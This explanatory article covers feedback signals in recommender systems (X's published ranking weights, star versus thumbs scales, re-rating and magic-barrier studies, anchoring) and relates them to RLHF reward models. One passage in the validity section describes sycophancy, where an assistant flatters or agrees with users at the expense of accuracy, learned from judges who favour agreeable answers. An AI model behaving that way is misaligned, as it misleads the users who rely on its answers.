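# Star ratings, thumbs and behavioural signals in recommender systems, and what carries over to training AI assistants

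## How recommender systems and AI assistants use feedback

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show each person from a catalogue too large to look through. The catalogue may hold films, songs, products, videos or other people's posts. The system predicts how the person would respond to each item, sorts the items by that prediction and displays the top of the list. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude writes each answer afresh instead of choosing from a catalogue. Companies improve both kinds of product using feedback, which means people's reactions to what the product gave them before.

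Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a thumbs up or down, a survey answer or a choice between two responses. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a company records for other reasons and interprets as a sign of preference, such as clicking a link, skipping a song, spending time on a video or copying an answer into a document. Engagement is measured use of a product, such as clicks, viewing time, messages sent or return visits. It may not reflect what people value.

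### From feedback to a ranked list

Large recommenders work in stages, because running the best model on every item would take too long. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a quick first step cuts the catalogue down to a set of candidates and a slower model then scores each one. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the main feed of X (Twitter until 2023) through code that the company released in 2025. It reports that the first step gathers about 1,700 posts when a user opens the feed.

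The score can be a prediction of the rating a user would give. The system learns from existing ratings and fills in the missing ones, so a film the user hasn't seen might have a predicted rating of 4.2 stars. The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Suppose the system predicts 4.5, 3 and 3.5 stars for three films, and the viewer gives them 4, 2 and 5. The errors are 0.5, 1 and −1.5. Their squares are 0.25, 1 and 2.25, which average 1.17, and the square root of 1.17 is 1.08 stars. This is higher than the average absolute error of 1 star because squaring gives large errors more weight.

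Prediction error does not fully measure how good a recommended list is. A system that predicts every rating half a star too high has an error of 0.5 but still puts the films in perfect order. Error is also measured only on items that somebody rated, and people do not rate at random. Hadash, Sar Shalom and Osadchy (2018) observe in *Rank and Rate* that a user first decides whether to interact with an item and only then rates it. A platform can also rank by more than the user's taste. *Popularity-Aware Item Weighting for Long-Tail Recommendation* (2018) proposes a score that combines the predicted rating with the platform's own preference for the item, in a proportion the platform sets.

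The other common target is the probability of an action. The model is trained on past cases in which a user did or did not click, play or buy, and it outputs a number between 0 and 1. The penalty for each case is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If it predicted a click with probability 0.8, the penalty is 0.22 if the user clicked and 1.61 if not. Training adjusts the model to make the total penalty small. The action usually stands in for something else the company cares about. *Privacy-Aware Recommender Systems Challenge on Twitter's Home Timeline* (2020), which sets out the rules of a public competition, acknowledges that many such systems optimise clicks or product views instead of the real business objective, such as revenue or keeping users.

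A model can also predict several things at once. *DRanker* (2026) describes a model for ordering titles on the Disney+ homepage that predicts both whether a user will engage with a title and for how long. An engagement score of 0.3 ranks a title above one with 0.2, but it doesn't mean that three in ten users would engage with the title, because the engineers drew the negative training examples at random.

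Several predictions need a rule for combining them, and the standard rule is a weighted sum:

score = (weight 1 × probability 1) + (weight 2 × probability 2) + …

X is the best public example because it published its working weights in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language news report, lists them: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link to a post, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. The table applies four of these weights to two imaginary posts.

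| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: contribution | Post B: probability | Post B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 20% | 0.100 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 0.2% | 0.010 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.05% | 0.010 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| **Score** | | | **0.097** | | **0.034** |

The viewer is twice as likely to like post B, and post A wins easily.

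These weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. X's engineers added a note to the code to explain this, because soon after the release people had divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that one report wipes out 468 likes. A rare action needs a large weight to affect the score. According to Antipov, a report is on average less than a thousandth as likely as a like, so even a weight of −234 takes away, on average, less than half of what the expected like adds.

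The probabilities come from a model trained on data, but people at the company choose the weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's walk through the same code, rightly treats the two as separate parts of the design, with about sixty predictions in one and a list of fixed numbers in the other. By setting the weights, a platform decides what counts as a good response. In the 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all 30 weights were zero because X kept the working values elsewhere, so outsiders could see which reactions the system predicted but not which ones it rewarded. Twitter had already published an earlier set of weights in 2023, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned at the time, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, that platforms adjust such weights often. By early December 2026, a like had risen to 0.708 and "not interested"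 had gone to −55.72, according to the reading in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who follows each release.

X then adjusts the summed score, for example by multiplying it by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. It records whether the viewer scrolls, likes, skips or leaves, and uses this data to train the next version of the model.

### From feedback to a trained assistant

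An AI assistant starts as a language model trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The model writes fluently, but it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. The best-known method for making it helpful is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

1. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt.
2. A person, either a paid annotator or an ordinary user, judges them. Most often this is a pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two responses is better.
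3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, on many thousands of such judgements. Its input is a prompt with a response and its output is a single number, high for the kind of response that people preferred.
4. The assistant writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This is the reinforcement learning proper, and it repeats over many rounds.

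In the fourth step, the reward model scores the responses in place of human judges. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, stress that any error in the reward model can misdirect everything that follows. They also mention a common precaution, a penalty that grows as the assistant moves away from the model it started as. The penalty makes sense because the reward model has learned from one range of responses, so its scores are less trustworthy outside that range.

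Companies vary the training method. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared pairs of responses, and a preference model trained on their comparisons supplied the main part of the reward. The engineers also trained smaller models on real conversations to predict reactions such as whether a user would give a thumbs up or keep chatting, and they experimented with adding these predictions to the reward. Such a reward resembles X's ranking score, which also combines several predicted reactions into one number. Other variants drop parts of the process. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers feedback from an AI judge instead of a person, and direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves without a separate reward model.

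### From comparisons to scores: the Bradley–Terry formula

A comparison records only that A is better than B, but the reward model has to output a number for A alone. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula in 1952 that relates such comparisons to individual scores.

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) builds it up in two steps. First give every item a positive strength, and let the probability that A beats B be A's share of their combined strength. With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins three times in four. Then write each strength as e (about 2.718) raised to the power of a score, which may be any number, positive or negative. If the scores are a and b, a little algebra gives

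P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference a − b, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, the difference is 1. The function then gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 1 / 1.37 ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

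Training uses the same logarithmic penalty as a click predictor. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, training raises B's score and lowers A's. *RENEW* (2026), which applies the method to simulated environments, labels a tie 0.5, halfway between a win and a loss.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1. Unlike star ratings, which are at least meant to measure how good something is, these scores don't show whether either response was good. Two terrible answers may be 3 points apart. The formula also gives each response only one score for a given prompt. A prediction of 73% for A could therefore describe a crowd in which everyone slightly prefers A but sometimes chooses B, or one in which 27% firmly and consistently prefer B.

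### The forms that feedback takes

Rating scales differ in how many options they offer. A unary scale has one (like), a binary scale has two (thumbs up or down), and a graded scale has several in order, such as stars or slider positions. Netflix and YouTube both used five stars before they moved to thumbs. Other forms of feedback are pairwise comparisons, behaviour and written comments. Recommender systems and AI assistants both use all of these forms.

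| Form | In a recommender | In an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unary | A like on a post | A "love" reaction to a chatbot's message |
| Binary | Thumbs up or down on a film | Thumbs up or down on an answer |
| Graded | One to five stars for a blender | An annotator's helpfulness score from 1 to 5 |
| Pairwise | Saying which of two films one prefers | Choosing the better of two answers |
| Behavioural | Skipping a song after ten seconds | Copying an answer, or replying to it |
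| Written | A product review | A comment on what went wrong, or a rewritten answer |

The forms of feedback differ most in what missing feedback means. A comparison requires the user to judge both responses. A like button can't record dislike, and a post without a like may have bored the reader, pleased a reader who never presses buttons, or gone unread. Wang and colleagues model copying as the product of two conditions, so a user copies an answer only if they liked it and are inclined to copy things on that occasion. When the user doesn't copy, the log doesn't show which condition failed.

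### Validity, selection bias, calibration and reliability

Validity is how far a signal measures what people take it to measure. If a shopkeeper counts visitors to gauge how much people like the shop, the count can be accurate and still mislead, because people also come in to escape the rain. A platform that treats viewing time as satisfaction takes the same kind of risk, and so does a developer who treats a thumbs up as proof that an answer was correct. The validity failure that most worries people who train assistants is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. If judges favour agreeable answers, a reward model trained on their judgements will learn to favour them too.

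Selection bias is distortion that arises because the cases that get feedback differ from those that don't. A gym that surveys only the people exercising there will overestimate how satisfied its members are, because those who have stopped coming aren't there to answer. Wang and colleagues give an example involving AI assistants. Users often copy a good answer to a factual question but seldom copy casual conversation, even when they enjoy it. A reward model that treated every uncopied response as bad would learn to undervalue conversation.

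Scores are calibrated if a given score means the same thing across people, times and scales. A 7 out of 10 from a strict teacher may be equivalent to a 9 from a generous one, so anyone who pools their marks will misjudge the pupils, even though each teacher ranked their own class correctly. Predictions can also be calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Pairwise comparison partly avoids the problem of differing standards, because each judge compares two responses by a single personal standard, but it doesn't show how good the responses are.

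Reliability is how consistently a person gives the same answer when asked again, if their opinion has not changed. For example, a diner might give a restaurant four stars on the way out and three a week later, even though their opinion of the meal is the same. Such inconsistencies tend to cancel out in an average over thousands of diners, unlike a bias that the diners share. They do not cancel out when a system must work out one person's taste from only a handful of ratings. Researchers have to ask the same people about the same things twice to measure how large these inconsistencies are.

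## Studies that ask people to rate the same thing twice

*Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) describes one of the earliest film recommenders, an email service run at the telephone research company Bellcore. Users sent in scores from 1 to 10 for films they had seen and received suggestions in return. Six weeks after 100 early users had first sent in scores, the researchers asked them to score the same films again. Twenty-two replied. The researchers discarded three replies as copies because they matched the first scores perfectly. For the other 19 users, the correlation between the first and second scores was 0.83, where 1 means the two sets rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means they show no such pattern.

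This kind of correlation is called test–retest reliability. Hill and colleagues rightly presented theirs as a rough estimate, since most of the people they asked did not reply, and anyone willing to go through a list of 500 films a second time is probably a more careful rater than most.

### Separating noise from a change of opinion

Suppose a viewer gives a film four stars in March and two in May. She may have clicked carelessly one of those times, or she may have seen the film again and liked it less. The ratings alone don't show which happened, so a correlation between two trials reflects both the unreliability of the scale and real changes of opinion.

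A third rating helps separate noise from changes of opinion. Noise is independent in each trial, so it weakens the correlation between any two trials by the same amount. Changes of opinion accumulate, so they weaken the correlation between the first and third trials most.

Xavier Amatriain, Josep Pujol and Nuria Oliver used this idea in 2009. They asked 118 people to rate 100 films on three occasions, with at least one day between the first and second trials and at least fifteen days between the second and third. Their analysis follows a method that David Heise published in a sociology journal in 1969. Let R be the reliability of the scale, s12 the correlation between people's true opinions at trials 1 and 2, and s23 the same for trials 2 and 3. If each change of opinion is unrelated to the one before, the observed correlations are

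r12 = R × s12

r23 = R × s23

r13 = R × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third removes both opinion terms:

R = r12 × r23 / r13 = 0.8986 × 0.9028 / 0.8783 ≈ 0.924

So about 92% of the variation in the ratings reflected differences in opinion, and just under 8% was noise. The same equations give the stability of the opinions, which is 0.973 between the first two trials and 0.977 between the last two. This is slightly odd, because opinions apparently changed no more over the second interval, which was at least two weeks long, than over the first, which could be a single day. Perhaps people were still getting used to the task in the first trial. The estimate would still be usable, since if reliability differs between trials, the formula gives the reliability of the middle one. Memory is a bigger problem, because people who repeat a four-star rating only because they remember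 giving it yesterday make the scale look more reliable than it is.

Stability also depended on the rating, with one and five stars the most stable and two and three stars the least. This is partly because a rating at either end of the scale can move in only one direction, while a rating in between can move in both. The usual error measure doesn't account for this difference in stability, and gives a change from two stars to three the same weight as one from four to five.

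Removing the twos and threes from a dataset would tend to raise its reliability, but much of the gain would come from how correlation is calculated. A correlation depends on how spread out the scores are, so it tends to rise when the middle of the range is missing and to fall when the ends are. The recommender would also lose the data on which films people felt lukewarm about.

### The magic barrier

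If people's ratings fluctuate, even a system that knew their opinions exactly would mispredict many of their ratings. Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues named this limit on accuracy the "magic barrier" in 2004. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* (2012) defines it as the lowest error one can expect from any algorithm.

Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, derive the barrier from a simple model. Each rating is the person's expected rating for that film, meaning the average they would give over many occasions, plus a random error that averages zero. The best possible system always predicts the expected rating. That leaves only the random error, so the barrier equals the standard deviation, or typical size, of that error.

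When Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver compared pairs of their trials, the root mean squared difference between a person's two ratings of the same film was between 0.557 and 0.637 stars. They took this as the lowest error any predictor could achieve.

That figure is too high, as a small example shows. A viewer whose true opinion of a film is 3.5 stars might give it three stars half the time and four the other half. A system that predicts 3.5 is always wrong by 0.5. Two of the viewer's ratings agree half the time and differ by a full star the other half, so their root mean squared difference is the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. The earlier rating predicts the later one less accurately than the viewer's true opinion does, because the earlier rating is noisy too.

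If both ratings carry equal and independent noise, the difference between them is typically √2 times as large as the noise in either one. Dividing by √2 lowers the floor to between 0.39 and 0.45 stars.

Hill and colleagues had made the equivalent correction fourteen years earlier. They explained that two ratings of the same item both contain noise, but a perfect predictor would add none of its own. The highest correlation it could reach with people's ratings is therefore the square root of the ratings' reliability. Ratings on their service had a reliability of 0.83, so the limit was 0.91. Their best method reached 0.62.

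The correction changes how much of the error in the Netflix Prize can be attributed to noise. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings with 10% less error than its own system, which meant a root mean squared error of 0.8563 on the ratings behind the public leaderboard. For a system that just met this target, noise would account for 42% to 55% of the squared error with the uncorrected floor, but 21% to 28% with the corrected one. If the corrected floor is right, most of the remaining error came from what the systems failed to learn about people's tastes.

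Neither interpretation is secure, because the floor comes from 118 people who rated a fixed list of films three times. Netflix's customers rated films over several years, and members of a household might have shared an account, so their ratings were probably noisier. If people partly repeat their earlier answers from memory, the noise in the two ratings is not independent, and the corrected figure is too low.

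Jasberg and Sizov (2017) collected more repetitions in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*. Sixty-seven people watched trailers and rated them on a five-star scale in five rounds. The researchers recorded the ratings of five trailers and used another five as distractors, to make earlier answers harder to remember. About 35% of the ratings stayed the same in all five rounds, roughly half moved between two values, and the remaining 15% took three or more.

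Their estimate of the barrier is 0.73 stars, well above the 0.39 to 0.45 from the film study. However, they calculated it from only the 213 of 335 combinations of person and trailer in which the rating varied. Including the other 122 as zero noise lowers the estimate to 0.58. They also divided the sum of squared deviations by five, the number of ratings, but an unbiased estimate of the variance divides by four. Correcting this as well raises the barrier to about 0.65.

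Jasberg and Sizov also applied their noise distribution to the 2.8 million ratings that Netflix had held back, and obtained a barrier of 0.669. The winning entry's error was 0.8567 on the hidden portion that decided the prize, so they concluded that an improvement of about 20% was still possible. These estimates draw on ratings of trailers and ratings by paid online workers, so they may not carry over exactly to Netflix customers rating films. But all of them are below the winning score, so the competition does not seem to have reached the barrier.

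The same experiment shows that noise can distort comparisons between systems well before they reach that point. Jasberg and Sizov scored three artificial recommenders against each round of ratings, and the perfect predictor among them did not always come first. When two systems are both good, the noise in a single round can decide which one looks better, and a company may pay for an improvement that would vanish if the same people rated the same items again.

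### Second ratings on working film sites

Researchers at Moviepilot, a German film recommendation site with more than a million users, compared new ratings with ones people had given during normal use of the site, whereas in a laboratory study the researchers choose the films and set the schedule. For about three weeks in spring 2011, users could take a survey that showed them random films they had already rated. Said and Bellogín report that 306 people re-rated at least 20 films each, giving 6,299 new ratings in total, on a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. The survey answers did not appear in users' profiles or affect their recommendations.

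The Moviepilot data have only two ratings per film from each user, so they can't separate noise from changed opinions. Two papers use the same 6,299 pairs of ratings, but their formulas give barriers that differ by a factor of two. Said and Bellogín measure how far each rating lies from the average of the pair, which is half the difference between the two ratings. *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, by Bellogín, Said and de Vries, uses the whole difference, as Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver did. If a user gave a film 7 and later 8, the first method counts an error of 0.5 and the second an error of 1, while the correct contribution under the noise model is 0.71.

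Comparisons between users are still valid, because either formula ranks them in the same order from most to least consistent. Bellogín and colleagues wanted to identify inconsistent users without asking anyone to rate twice. They found that people whose ratings varied little within a genre also tended to give more similar ratings when they rated the same item again, with a correlation of about 0.4. A standard recommender also predicted these people's ratings more accurately. On a 100-point scale, its error was 20.1 for the half of users whose ratings varied least within genres and 26.3 for the rest.

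Consistency does not make these users' ratings more informative. The correlation was just as strong when the researchers ignored genres and looked only at how widely a user's scores were spread. Someone who gives nearly every film a 7 can easily repeat that score, and a system can easily predict it, but the score is little help in working out which films the person prefers.

The newest evidence covers much longer intervals. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses ratings from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender at the University of Minnesota, where members rate in half-star steps. In 2023 and 2024 the homepage asked members about particular films, and those who had seen a film could rate it again. In 1,444 cases the earlier rating was at least 30 days old, and the median gap was three years. The two ratings matched exactly in 49% of these cases and had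 a correlation of 0.86.

| Study | Raters | Time between ratings | Correlation | Highest possible correlation for a predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | 19 | Six weeks | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver | 118 | At least one day or fifteen days | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| Chen and colleagues | 615 | Median of three years | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The last column is the square root of the one before it. The correlations are only loosely comparable, because each depends on how varied the films and the raters were. Even so, a three-year gap between ratings lowered the correlation surprisingly little, which suggests that most people's opinions of most films change little over that time.

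Chen and colleagues call the agreement between repeat ratings "a reference, not a ceiling" because a forecast of someone's stable taste can predict their new rating better than a single noisy rating from years ago can. The floor needs correcting for the same reason. Actual forecasts fall well short of the agreement between repeat ratings. Members' guesses about how they would rate films they had not seen had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings they later gave, and the best recommender in the study reached 0.59.

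The MovieLens data also provide a partial test of whether people repeat ratings they remember. In 238 cases, members said they had not seen a film they had rated, typically about four years earlier. Their guesses about these films still correlated at 0.67 with their old ratings. Since they had forgotten the films, they were unlikely to be repeating a remembered number. They may have relied on the films' reputations, though, since most of the films were popular and recommenders predicted the old ratings at least as well as the guesses did.

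### Using second ratings to clean data

If noise in ratings limits accuracy, a platform could reduce it by asking users to rate items again. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009), in *Rate it again*, proposed an algorithm that uses second ratings to clean a dataset before a recommender learns from it, and reported very significant gains in accuracy. When the noise in two ratings is independent and equal in size, averaging them reduces it by about 30%.

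Re-rating tries users' patience and takes time they could use to rate something new. Amatriain and colleagues accepted that nobody will re-rate everything, and studied the gains from repeating only some ratings. Repeats make most sense where the existing rating is doubtful, as with the unstable twos and threes.

A lower error after cleaning can also overstate the improvement. If engineers clean the test ratings as well as the training ratings, the error falls partly because the test ratings have become easier to predict. *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems*, a survey of this research, adds that commercial systems judge success by what people buy from the recommendations, not by prediction error. Cleaning the data is worthwhile only if it changes what the system recommends.

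In *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, Sguerra, Tran and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to behaviour instead of ratings, using repeated listening on the music service Deezer.

### Consistent answers that measure the wrong thing

A re-rating study detects only what changes between one rating and the next. Suppose a viewer adds a star to every serious documentary because it seems worthy, whether or not she enjoyed it. Both ratings include the extra star, so comparing them doesn't reveal it, however many times she rates the film. Her ratings could be perfectly consistent, and a system that relied on them would still keep recommending films she admires but doesn't want to watch.

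The platform can cause such a bias. Dan Cosley and colleagues found in 2003 that showing people a predicted rating pulls their own ratings towards it. If the prediction is shown both times, it can make the two answers agree.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people who judge AI responses can also be inconsistent when they repeat a judgement. Even annotators who answer very consistently may interpret "helpful" differently, with one taking it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. A reward model trained on their pooled judgements will mix these two qualities under one name.

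Poor agreement between repeated ratings is easier to interpret than good agreement. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated little with their answers to the same questions at another time. He suspected that many of them had no opinion to report. Poor agreement is therefore a reason to doubt a measure. Even when agreement is good, researchers need evidence from outside the ratings to check that they are measuring the right thing, such as what people go on to choose or how they explain the question they thought they were answering.

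## Experiments that vary the scale or what the rater sees

Asking people the same question twice can't reveal a bias that affects both answers equally. To find such a bias, researchers keep the items the same and change the scale or what people see before they answer, such as the system's prediction or other people's votes.

### How long each scale takes

Sparling and Sen, in *Rating* (2011), analysed 12,847 ratings from an online survey that 348 people completed in February 2010. Participants rated films and the helpfulness of Amazon product reviews on four scales: a like button, thumbs up or down, five stars and a 100-point slider. Each person used all four scales, two for films and two for reviews. Each page showed either 20 films or seven reviews.

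| Scale | Seconds per film | Seconds per review | Share of items rated | Satisfaction with the scale (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 3.12 | 13.59 | 39.4% | 2.78 |
| Thumbs | 3.91 | 15.47 | 73.9% | 3.48 |
| Five stars | 4.09 | 16.39 | 69.5% | 4.17 |
| Slider | 5.13 | 17.06 | 67.9% | 2.56 |

Across films and reviews combined, rating times differed significantly between every pair of scales except thumbs and stars. The like button was quickest partly because people don't have to do anything for items they dislike, which also explains why they rated a low share of items with it.

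Sparling and Sen divided the time spent on each page by the number of items on it, including unrated ones. People rated only 56% of the films, often because they hadn't seen the others, so counting only rated films gives an average of about seven seconds per rating instead of four. Participants also earned points for speed. The comparison between scales is therefore more trustworthy than the times themselves.

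Participants gave about 6% more ratings with thumbs than with stars. The gain may have been small because they had volunteered to rate things, whereas users of a live service can ignore the buttons. Netflix reported a much larger increase when it tested thumbs on its own customers.

Sparling and Sen also tried to measure concentration, using a button in the corner of the page that slowly turned red. Participants had to click it when they noticed, and people who are absorbed in a task should take longer to react. Participants took 5.5 seconds when rating with the like button and between 5.9 and 6.1 with the other three scales, which did not differ reliably from one another. So there is no good evidence that choosing among five stars takes more concentration than choosing between two thumbs.

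People also took longer to give ratings in the middle of a scale than at the ends. Giving a review three stars took about 2.5 seconds longer than giving it one. Part of the difference came from reading. Review length affected the time least when people gave one or five stars, which suggests that they stopped reading closely once they had made up their minds. In the repeated-rating study by Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, middling ratings (twos and threes) were also the least stable.

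### How much information a rating carries

A rating scale that takes longer to use may be worth using if each rating reveals more about the person's taste. In *How Many Bits Per Rating* (2012), Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues proposed measuring this information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Their measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. For quantities X and Y, it is

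I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

The sum covers every pair of values x and y. P(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together, and P(x) × P(y) is what that probability would be if X and Y were unrelated. When X and Y are unrelated, their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so X and Y share no information.

Ideally, X would be a person's preference and Y their rating, but nobody can observe a preference directly, so Kluver and colleagues used two ratings of the same item instead. If the person's preference is the only thing connecting the two ratings, they can't share more information than one of them carries about the preference. The first rating helps predict the second only through the information it carries about the preference, and noise in the second can only reduce that information. The shared information is therefore a lower bound on how much information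 a rating carries about preference, which is a case of the data processing inequality.

For example, suppose a viewer likes half of all films and gives the same thumb 90% of the time when asked again. Two thumbs up and two thumbs down each have a probability of 0.45, and each of the two mixed results has a probability of 0.05. If the two answers were unrelated, all four probabilities would be 0.25. The shared information is

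0.9 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits

If she makes mistakes equally often on both occasions, she must press the wrong thumb about 5% of the time to produce this pattern. Each thumb then carries about 0.70 bits of information on her preference. The lower bound of 0.53 bits still holds, but it falls below this figure because it includes the noise of both ratings.

The method assumes that the noise in the two ratings is independent and that both ratings reflect the same preference. The first assumption matters more, because if a viewer remembers her first rating, the noise is not independent and the result may no longer be a lower bound. If she changes her mind between the two ratings, the ratings share less information, so the bound still holds but is even further below the true value.

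Kluver and colleagues applied the method to ratings from an earlier experiment, reported in *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003). In that experiment, MovieLens members re-rated films on three scales.

| Scale | Bits per rating (estimate) | Most the scale could carry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points (thumbs) | 0.423 | 1.00 |
| 6 points (−3 to +3 without zero) | 0.825 | 2.58 |
| 10 points (half-stars) | 0.813 | 3.32 |

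A half-star rating carried almost twice as much information as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but going from a six-point scale to a ten-point one added none. In simulations by Kluver and colleagues, extra options also increased the information in a rating only up to a limit, and noisier ratings carried less.

To account for speed, they divided the bits by the time each rating takes, using Sparling and Sen's timings. Thumbs give 0.423 bits in 3.91 seconds, or 0.108 bits per second. For the ten-point scale, they got 0.188 bits per second. Sparling and Sen had not timed a ten-point scale, but this figure implies about 4.3 seconds per film, which is plausible because it lies between their times for stars and the slider. The exact time hardly matters, since a ten-point rating would have to take 7.5 seconds to give as few bits per second as thumbs.

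The estimates of bits per rating are less certain than the rating times, because Cosley and colleagues designed their experiment for another purpose and the members' original ratings were all in stars. Kluver and colleagues described a better test, which would assign people to different scales, have them rate the same films twice, and compare how much information the two sets of ratings share. They noted that nobody had run it.

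### Fewer options or fewer ratings

Bits per second is a useful measure for people who will give ratings whatever the scale, but it leaves out those who see five stars and decide not to rate. On the estimates above, a platform that switched from half-stars to thumbs would need about 1.9 times as many ratings to collect the same amount of information.

Peska and Balcar (2022) reached a conclusion much more favourable to simple scales in *The Effect of Feedback Granularity on Recommender Systems Performance*. They took existing ratings from MovieLens and LibraryThing, a website where people catalogue their books, and converted them to coarser scales by calculation. To imitate users who give fewer ratings, they deleted a random 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training data. They trained four standard recommendation algorithms and compared the resulting lists, mainly by a score that gives more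 credit for good items near the top.

Some algorithms did slightly better with finer scales, but in most cases losing even a small amount of data did more harm than having fewer rating options. The smallest cut in data was 5%, about the size of the difference between thumbs and stars in Sparling and Sen's survey, so that difference could be enough to favour thumbs.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Kluver and colleagues estimated how much information each rating gives about a person's preference, while Peska and Balcar tested how well an algorithm could use ratings to order a list. Peska and Balcar suggested that their algorithms could separate items a user quite liked from irrelevant ones, but not from items the user loved. A finer scale records the difference between liked and loved items, but it can't improve a list made by an algorithm that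 fails to learn that difference. They also pointed out that the ratings in both datasets were concentrated on a few values, so raters rarely used many of the options on the finer scales.

The simulation deletes ratings at random, but in practice the people who stop rating may differ in taste from those who continue. Losing their ratings could distort the data as well as shrink it, so the simulation may understate the harm done by a scale that discourages people from rating. But it also assumes that people would use thumbs exactly as a formula converts their stars, which is doubtful.

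### The pull of a displayed prediction

A recommender often shows its predicted rating next to the buttons the user rates with. Cosley and colleagues tested whether this affects ratings by showing some members deliberately inaccurate predictions. Members tended to rate towards the number shown, whether or not it was accurate. They could tell when a system was manipulating its predictions, but the predictions still influenced their ratings.

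In later laboratory experiments, reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues surveyed people about television programmes immediately after they watched them, and the displayed predictions still shifted their ratings. This makes it less likely that the members above, who were rating films from memory, merely used the prediction to fill in for a faded impression. Psychologists call it anchoring when people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen.

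The effect is a problem for any system that learns from ratings. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues explain in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022) that developers treat ratings as the ground truth and check predictions against them. This works only if the ratings don't depend on the predictions. If they do, the system is partly checking its predictions against themselves.

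Suppose the system predicts four stars for a film that a viewer would otherwise give three. If seeing the prediction moves her rating 30% of the way towards four, she gives the film 3.3. The system records an error of 0.7 stars instead of 1, so it appears more accurate than it is. It then learns from the 3.3 and will predict too high for her again, and perhaps for people with similar taste.

Chen and colleagues describe a field experiment on MovieLens by Aridor and others in which recommendations also changed how much members expected to like films they had not seen, and through this what they watched. A recommender is meant to change what people choose, but changing the ratings they give afterwards is a side effect that makes the next recommendation harder to get right.

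### Whether the display can reduce the pull

If a number acts as an anchor, a vaguer or more pictorial display might influence ratings less. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, using randomised laboratory experiments with jokes. Participants first rated some jokes, and a recommender used those ratings to predict their ratings of others. The screen showed the real prediction for some of the later jokes and a prediction raised or lowered by one star for the rest.

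The recommender was not biased overall. When participants rated jokes without seeing a prediction, the average rating differed from the average prediction by only 0.005 stars. The researchers then compared ratings given after raised predictions with those given after lowered ones, controlling for the real prediction in each case. Different groups of participants saw different displays.

| How the screen showed the prediction | Difference between ratings after raised and lowered predictions, in stars |
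|---|---|
| Binary | 0.45 |
| Graphic, vague | 0.48 |
| Graphic, precise | 0.49 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Numeric, vague | 0.77 |
| Numeric, precise | 0.80 |

The raised and lowered predictions were two stars apart, and ratings moved by 22% to 40% of that gap. Every display had a clear effect.

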